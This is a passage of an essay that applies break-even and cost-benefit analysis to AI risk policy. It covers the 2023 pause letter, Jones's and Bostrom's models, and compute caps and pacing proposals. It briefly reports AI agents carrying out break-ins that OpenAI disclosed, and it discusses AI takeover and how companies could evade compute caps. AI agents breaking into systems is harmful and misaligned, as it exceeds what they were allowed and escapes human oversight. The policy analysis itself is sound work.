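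net benefit = *p*·*e*·*L* − *C* − *A*.

The measure breaks even when this equals zero, which gives the break-even probability

*p*\* = (*C* + *A*) / (*e*·*L*).

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a law would remove a fifth of the risk, so *L* = 1,000 and *e* = 0.2. The law's ordinary cost is 1.5 and the expected harm from misuse is 0.5. Then *p*\* = 2 / 200 = 1%, so on these figures anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is higher than 1% should support the law. The table starts with a 5% chance and then changes the forecasts.

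| Forecast | Expected loss averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 5% | 10 | +8 |
| *p* falls to 2% | 4 | +2 |
| *p* falls to 0.5% | 1 | −1 |
| *p* stays at 5%, *e* falls to 0.02 | 1 | −1 |
| *p* stays at 5%, *A* rises to 9 | 10 | −0.5 |

A supporter could lower her estimate of the risk from 5% to 2% and still support the law. But she would have to stop supporting it if she now expected it to remove only a fiftieth of the risk, or expected the harm from misuse to exceed 8.5, even if her estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about the law.

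Smaller unfavorable changes can also add up. If *p* is 2% and *e* is 0.1, the law averts an expected loss of 2 and only just breaks even, although neither change alone would have made the case for it fail.

Whether the case is fragile depends on how widely reasonable people's estimates differ. If the other figures were settled and informed estimates of *p* ran from 2% to 10%, the law would pass the test at every estimate, so the case would be conditional but not fragile. If the estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%, the case would be fragile. The formula doesn't determine which range is reasonable.

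Even a fragile case can be good enough to act on. Suppose a legislator gives 90% weight to a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and 10% weight to a 20% chance. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.18%, which is more than twice the break-even point. She should vote for the law now, even though she will probably turn out to have overestimated the danger. In *Breaking Bad?*, an essay on how American regulators use break-even analysis, the law professor Daniel Farber (2014) warns agencies against asking only whether a harm will more likely than not exceed the break-even level, because they would then ignore a small chance that it exceeds that level by a wide margin.

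Farber doubts the method in general. Agencies turn to it when they know too little to estimate a risk, and he sees no reason to assume that they can then judge reliably whether the risk is above or below a threshold. A legislator who knows that the break-even figure is 1% knows what she would have to believe to support the law, but she still has to work out whether to believe it.

### Precautions that turn out unneeded

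A theatre owner pays an inspector $500 to check her wiring. If one such inspection in a thousand prevents a fire that would cost $2 million, each saves $2,000 on average. She is therefore right to pay for it, even if the inspector finds nothing wrong and the theatre never burns down. The same is true of nearly all the other owners who got nothing for their $500. If she had knowingly hired someone with no training in wiring, her decision would have been wrong when she made it, even if he had found a smouldering cable by chance.

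The AI law in the example is in the same position. With *p* at 5% and *e* at 0.2, it prevents a catastrophe in one case out of 100. In 95 cases no catastrophe was coming, and in four the catastrophe happens despite the law. So the law will look unnecessary or useless 99 times out of 100, even though it easily passes the cost-benefit test.

Supporters could abuse this point, because it seems to excuse any precaution. We should still ask what evidence they had for their estimate at the time and whether they had thought about how the measure would work. We can also check their forecasts of less serious events. Someone who expects a disaster from AI may well expect smaller accidents first, and if she predicted many and none came, that counts against her.

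### When one measure fails

In the formula, *p* and *L* describe the danger, while *e*, *C* and *A* describe one response to it. If engineers discover that a planned flood barrier would leak, the town loses its reason to build it. The river is still as likely to flood, so the town might consider pumps instead.

Many objections to AI laws are about the laws themselves rather than the danger they address. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a worldwide pause would need every government and computer company to comply, that each would have strong reasons to cheat, and that nobody could enforce the agreement against a powerful state. It adds that a pause that did work would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide. In the formula's terms, a global pause has a low *e*, and raising *e* would also raise *A*. This is a serious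 objection to a global pause however dangerous AI may be. It has much less force against a national law that requires developers to submit their models for testing, because testers can find a fault in an American model without China's agreement.

A fall in *p* weakens the case for every measure, but those with a low break-even probability can still be justified. Suppose a disclosure law removes a fiftieth of the risk, with an ordinary cost of 0.05 and an expected misuse cost of 0.01. Its break-even probability is 0.06 / 20 = 0.3%. Someone who now puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% should give up the law in the table but keep the disclosure law.

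Some people treat the aim as settled and argue only about the means. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* explains, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doesn't insist on full cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophic damage. He asks regulators to be cost-effective, choosing the cheapest way to reach their goal. Under this approach, if one measure fails, the regulator looks for another. This does little to persuade people who doubt that the danger exists.

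### The 2023 pause letter in hindsight

The open letter of March 2023 is a real case where these distinctions apply. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written for the first anniversary, reported that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up.

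In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge that, with hindsight, the letter "seems premature". They write that more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm" and that continued scaling has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. They add that perhaps no policy action is warranted even now. The two MIT economists nonetheless defend caps on how fast a technology may grow. The critic at the Internet Governance Project observes more bluntly that three years later "humans are still around".

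How much three years without a catastrophe should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose that in 2023 someone was undecided between two views, one that put the chance of catastrophe over those years at 5% and one that put it at 0.1%. Both views made survival very likely (95% and 99.9%), so by Bayes' rule her confidence in the 5% view should fall only from 50% to about 49%. If the gloomier view had instead put the chance at 90%, her confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 9%. The three years are therefore strong evidence against the view that disaster by 2026 was nearly certain, and hardly any evidence against the view that it was a small but intolerable risk.

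Koh and Sanguanmoo's observation is slightly stronger than the critic's because they mention the absence of any significant harm. Anyone who expected serious accidents well before a catastrophe should lower her estimate further. But relying on the absence of past harm has a known danger. Farber notes that an agency that approves risky projects for years without incident will tend to dismiss the risk as insignificant. He lists offshore blowouts and nuclear meltdowns among the disasters that officials failed to anticipate.

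If training had paused for exactly six months, the lessons scaling has taught since 2023 would have come roughly six months later, which seems a modest drawback. The objection is much stronger if the pause would have lasted longer, and the letter allowed for that. It said that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". Aaronson asked at the time when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, and the letter contained no clear answer.

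He also asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. A friend who had signed told him that researchers had barely begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT when GPT-4 made the work obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. The Future of Life Institute said that companies could use the time to coordinate. It admitted that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would build political will for it.

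Amodei makes the criticism in a more general form. He thinks pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he says studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong. This is mostly a claim about *e*, since it implies that a pause could remove much more of the risk in 2026 than in 2023.

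These objections weaken the letter's case more than the quiet years do, because they apply to the decision as it stood in March 2023. Aaronson could raise his without knowing what would happen next. Amodei had hindsight, and he runs a company that the pause would have stopped, but he too is describing what researchers could have learned from the models they had then. If he is right, the pause was probably a poor measure when its supporters proposed it, even if they were right to be worried.

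The letter's wider aims made more progress than the pause. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large pools of compute, and legal liability for harm. Within a year, Aguirre could point to an American executive order that made developers share safety test results with the government, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the EU AI Act. He thought these steps were far from enough and called the letter's proposals "more urgent than ever". In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a new letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. As Mowshowitz stresses, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and people who think a pause is premature can consistently want the means to carry one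 out.

Koh and Sanguanmoo published their verdict in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so "no significant harm" may still be accurate. But he counts the incident as a warning, because a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe. The incident should raise estimates of the risk from here on, but it doesn't show that the 2023 letter was right. If the labs had paused for six months and then carried on as before, the same break-ins might have happened around January 2027.

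## Cost-benefit estimates for reducing AI risk, and what reverses them

A legislator needs real numbers to use a break-even formula, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both tried to supply them. Jones concludes that the United States could justify spending several per cent of its income on making AI safer. Bostrom calculates that people alive today might gain from building superintelligence even if it were quite likely to kill them. They address different questions, and small changes in their assumptions produce very different answers.

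### What a small chance of extinction is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American regulators place on preventing a death, typically about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the payment over that time, at about 5–10% of their income a year. This calculation counts only the benefit to the people paying, not to future generations.

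Jones also points to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount, but the response shows that a society will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of death.

The $100,000 would buy complete removal of the risk, and nobody knows how to do that at any price. So Jones builds a model in which one representative person divides her income between ordinary consumption and safety. The more she spends on safety, the lower the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period. She should keep spending until another dollar would do her as much good in the shops. At that point

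*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a rough answer, Jones uses low values for *η*, *δ* and *v*. He sets *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1%, and *v* at about 180, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

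In the full model, the effectiveness of further spending depends on how much people have already spent. Jones assumes that money could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years. With these baseline values, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best annual spending falls to 8.3% of GDP.

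Making safety spending either less or more effective lowers the optimal share. The share falls to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It falls to 12.5% if the same spending would remove four-fifths, because less money is then needed to remove most of that risk.

Sometimes even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones's approximate condition for this is

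*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. In the baseline case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would fall to 0.6 and the optimum would be to spend nothing. A risk of 0.1% would have the same result.

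Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing them at random from wide ranges. The value of a life, for instance, varied from $5 million to $15 million.

| Assumptions | Average optimal share of GDP | Runs with an optimum of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0% and 2%, future people ignored | 8.1% | 33.1% |
| Same risk, modest concern for future people | 18.4% | 15.0% |
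| Risk between 0% and 10%, future people ignored | 20.7% | 12.8% |

"Modest concern" means counting a future population as large as today's. A third of the combinations in Jones's main simulation reverse the case for spending, mainly those that combine a low risk with ineffective spending. If his ranges describe reasonable disagreement, the case is fragile. Spending could still be right, because the runs where it saves many lives may outweigh those where it is wasted.

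### A mismatch between years and decades

The largest of these percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the decade as one period and counts spending as a share of ten years' income. But it sets the value of a life at 180 years of consumption, when the matching figure would be 18 decades. The paper's introduction avoids the problem because Jones divides the $100,000 by the number of years there. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the simulation results unchanged.

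With the units corrected and the other baseline values unchanged, the optimum at a 1% risk is to spend nothing, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The optimal shares that Jones gives for risks of 0.5% and 1%, which are 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP, apply instead to risks of 5% and 10%. The rough calculation gives 0.18% of GDP instead of 1.8%. In the main simulation, the optimum would be zero in well over half of the runs.

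The simpler argument from the value of life still holds. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total. Jones says in his slides that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. A decade of that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. His baseline assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.01 points, but they are guesses, and the first projects in a neglected field may well achieve more. So the case for spending depends mostly on how much the money would reduce the risk, and Jones has no data on that.

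### How much risk prosperity could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks when people should accept the danger of AI for the sake of its benefits. Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to the average American. The expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the gamble is worth taking. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, and people should switch the AI off at once.

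At a 1% risk they should still stop eventually. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times as much. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, *γ* (gamma), measures this. When *γ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When *γ* is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit, however rich the person becomes.

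Under log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones then considers a single gamble when people adopt the AI, and adds the possibility that it cures diseases. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

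| *γ* | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In his slides, Jones puts the acceptable risk at "2% or less" when *γ* is 2 or 3. In the 2023 version, the acceptable risk is that low only when *γ* is 3.

Halving mortality matters so much because it doubles life expectancy, from 100 years to 200, and in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A death from AI counts the same as a death from cancer, so a large cut in cancer deaths can make up for a large risk from AI. By contrast, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% when *γ* is 2.

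These cutoffs also depend on how much the economy would grow without AI. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to allow for growth by other means and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks. A country has less reason to take those risks if it can also get rich without AI, even if more slowly.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) centres the argument of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure.

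The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that successful AI kept everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, roughly 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. Even a 90% chance of extinction leaves an expected 140 years, three and a half times what people have now.

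The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom also calculates how long to delay a launch while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research cuts it by 5% of its current level each year, his formula gives a wait of almost nine years, with the risk still at 32% at launch. If research halves the risk every year, the wait is about four years and the risk at launch is 3.4%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety.

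Bostrom then builds more caution into the model by giving less weight to distant years and to additions to an already long life. He also lets safety research speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, since they can then test it directly. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

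Bostrom acknowledges that the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people who already exist, leaving out future generations and digital minds. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also says that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

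The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future people, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. He also doubts that the models capture what living people want. He says that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. He complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence.

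Bostrom states that his analysis is limited, which is a fair answer to the complaint about future people. Häggström expects that answer but still holds Bostrom responsible for what he chose to publish first. The point about consent is harder to answer because improving the model would not resolve it, just as a surgeon who is right about the odds still has to ask the patient. A ban raises the same problem as a launch, because it would overrule old and sick people, who, as Bostrom notes, have more reason than healthy young people to want an early launch.

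Bostrom says in a footnote that *x* can be read as the expected share of people who would die. On that reading, the arithmetic also implies that a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first looks worse if anything, since it would probably leave nobody to have children. Anyone who rejects both must care about something besides average life expectancy.

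### How the forecasts have moved

The best-known estimates of the danger come from AI researchers. Jones cites a 2024 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. With the units corrected, either median justifies heavy spending in Jones's model, but his own baseline of 1% justifies none. But "existential risk" usually includes disasters that people survive, such as permanently losing control of their future, so the chance that AI kills everyone may be lower than the survey figures suggest.

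A single survey can't show whether researchers are becoming more worried. Some prominent people are, Amodei among them, but they aren't a representative sample.

Forecasts of what AI can do have a clearer record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

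Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Professional researchers missed by much more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow.

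Forecasters haven't always been so inaccurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment yet.

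People who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger by as much. Todd scored predictions about test results and revenue, but nobody can score a prediction of extinction in the same way. Faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for safety research and lawmaking. But more capable models can also help with safety research, and a richer society may be willing to pay more for protection. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up growth typically increases existential risk only if policy fails badly or the speed itself is dangerous. Both are possible with AI. Todd's scores suggest that dangerous abilities could arrive earlier than most people expect, so a law meant to precede them may have to pass sooner.

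A legislator also has to compare the chance of catastrophe if her bill passes with the chance if it fails, a kind of forecast that Todd didn't test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still an open problem whether they can do as well on conditional questions, such as what would follow if a party won. Until someone solves it, the effect of an AI law will remain harder to predict than AI progress.

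### From spending to compulsion

Even if Jones's figures were all correct, they wouldn't show that the government should force AI companies to do anything. The person in his model pays for safety out of her own income and gets the whole benefit, so she needs no regulator. A government that accepted the model could fund safety research from general taxation without regulating the companies.

Arguments that move from justifying spending on AI risk to justifying compulsion usually rely on externalities, which are costs that someone's decision imposes on other people. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by launching a model early, but doing so would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. Its 10,000 staff and owners value their own lives at $10 million each, so their share of the expected loss is $100 million. If they care only about themselves, they should launch. At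 the same value per life, the expected loss for the United States as a whole is about $3.4 trillion.

Concern for their own survival might do little to restrain the people in charge. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to take larger risks. Someone who expects to die in 30 years anyway has a lot to gain from a machine that might cure ageing, and she may not count the generations who would never be born.

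Jones says that the externalities are huge and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement could make at least one person better off without making anyone worse off. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that train AI and use the money for safety research, but only as a question for further study. He can't answer it with his model, because the model contains no companies or officials.

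Justifying the tax would require the same premises as justifying any other compulsory measure. The tax would have to reduce the risk, not just move data centres to countries without one, and officials would have to recognise and fund useful safety research. Economists could learn a good deal about both conditions, but not by refining an estimate of how much people would pay to stay alive.

Similarly, a reader can accept Bostrom's case for a pause and still reject a law that requires one. He finds a voluntary pause relatively attractive. A company with a technical lead uses some of that lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. This requires no new enforcement agency and can't easily become permanent. But Bostrom reckons that the leaders are only a few months ahead, and in some of his models the best pause lasts a year or more. Competitors would then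 have to stop too. If they refused, only a government or an international agreement could make them, and he thinks that either would carry greater risks of militarisation and a permanent ban.

### Changing one's mind about facts or about values

Evidence could in principle settle many of the disagreements in these models. Researchers can study whether a given safety method works and whether AI is actually lowering death rates. Someone who accepted a 20% risk because she expected AI to double the human lifespan should withdraw her support if AI turns out to add only a few years. Some evidence would arrive too late, especially evidence on whether a launch kills everyone, but people can still learn from smaller failures before then.

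No experiment could show how much future people matter, or whether a majority may gamble with the lives of a minority. Two legislators might agree on every probability in Jones's model and still vote differently because one counts only the living. The parity argument doesn't describe a supporter of AI limits who changes her mind for this kind of reason, because her forecasts haven't failed.

Risk aversion is partly an empirical question and partly a value judgement. Economists can estimate it from the choices people make, and Bostrom takes his figure for attitudes to extra years of life from research in health economics. Such research could show that most people are more cautious than a model assumes, but not that a government should treat the possible end of humanity the way a patient treats her own operation.

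Whether a change in values raises or lowers the acceptable risk can also depend on the facts. Jones gave much more weight to the future in the case where AI brings unlimited wealth. With *γ* at 2 and no medical benefits, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counted for more. When he assumed that AI would also halve mortality, the same change in values raised the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. A legislator who comes to care more about future generations therefore can't tell whether to become more cautious until she has decided what AI is likely to do for medicine.

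## Compute caps and speed limits set before the facts are known

Modest changes to Jones's assumptions move the best level of safety spending from a large share of GDP to nothing. A legislator who doubts that anyone will settle on the right assumptions in time might look for a robust rule, one that does acceptably across all the possibilities she can't rule out. Pennington defended markets in a similar way, arguing that they cope well with ignorance. Some economists now defend speed limits on technology on these grounds, and several people have proposed specific limits for AI.

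### What the proposals would limit

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that worries about AI takeover, published four options for pacing in August 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call them tentative and give example figures for each:

- A pause. Companies would stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
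- Compute minimums. At least 70% of a company's compute would go to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the work was really about safety.
- Older models for research. Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
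- A risk limit. Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the company would have to keep it below, say, a 1% existential risk per month.

The group would introduce these roughly in order, choosing either the compute minimums or the older-models rule. It likes the risk limit best in principle, because a company could go faster by using safer methods. But risk estimates are subjective, which makes this option the most vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

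In November two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), made a more specific proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would limit research on making models more capable to 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company with no cap uses 64% of its compute for such research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI improves AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to set up something more durable.

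On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

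Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time the waits would gain if they applied to every improved model. The estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
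| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, the six-week training delay gains only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has more effect later, when AI does more of the research. Lifland and Dean, who post on LessWrong as elifland and romeo (2026), consider caps similar to waiting periods or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, and would ideally combine the two.

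Some critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises his comparison of Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed 50 to 85. Lifland thinks the experiment gives Anthropic useful practice, but he wants companies to pause capability research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and that a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build it first.

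Others object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a good objection to relying on Anthropic's 14 days, but a weaker one to the legislation Amodei proposes, since a legislature could set a longer wait than any company would choose.

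### Whether less compute means less danger

Anyone defending a compute cap has to predict that less compute will mean less danger, that people will use the extra time well, and that no rival will pull ahead in the meantime.

The prediction about compute is weakest where a law is based on the size of a single training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's frontier AI law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶, so some of the year's most capable models seem to fall below its threshold.

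A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after.

The European Union chose a lower figure in its AI Act, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. They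 argued that regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but should use other evidence to decide what safeguards a model needs.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb puts its training compute at 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. Both powers help, but officials who use them have to assess what models can do, which the compute threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

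The 15% cap is less exposed to this problem because it also covers the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So someone who accepts all his claims about small training runs can still expect a cap on research compute to slow progress.

But the cap limits only the share of its compute that a company can use for research, and companies keep buying chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts a company's research compute by a factor of 4.3. If its total compute doubles every six months, its research compute will return to the old level in a little over a year, even if the company obeys the cap. The cap also gives the company a reason to buy chips faster.

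Companies could also cheat. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs such as compute look fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the fuller version of the cap proposal, concede that their basic accounting method couldn't verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to evade it. A company might run experiments on someone else's chips or mislabel capability research. They think further auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6%.

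Even honest companies would find it hard to label their work as safety or capability research, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the cap. The simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would be nearly impossible to evade, but it would leave no exempt compute for safety research, which is much of the reason for the delay. Exempting safety research would require regulators to make more judgments about which work qualifies.

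### Whether rivals would overtake

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. This is the most common objection to American limits, and people usually have China in mind as the rival.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes the safety case for delay holds and asks whether the United States can slow down and still stay ahead of China. He thinks it can, because he estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. America's research lead is only a few months, and China could eliminate it by stealing models or methods, but compute is much harder to steal.

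Research speeds up less than proportionally with extra compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. America could therefore give up some speed and still keep pace, or spend twice as much compute on research as China and use the rest for safety and security.

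His figures allow a rough test of the 15% cap. Suppose the Chinese lab has 1 unit of compute and the American lab has 3.5, and the Chinese lab spends 64% of its compute on capability research. The cap would limit the American lab to 0.525 units for this research, compared with the Chinese lab's 0.64. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, the American lab would move at about 90% of the Chinese lab's speed. On these assumptions, the cap would more than erase the American advantage in research compute, and the American lead would shrink slowly.

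An argument that relies on the American lab's compute advantage needs that advantage to last, and it could shrink faster if Chinese labs pooled their chips. If three equally large labs did so, the American lab's advantage in total compute would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. Parrack considers this danger, along with the possibility that export controls on chips fail.

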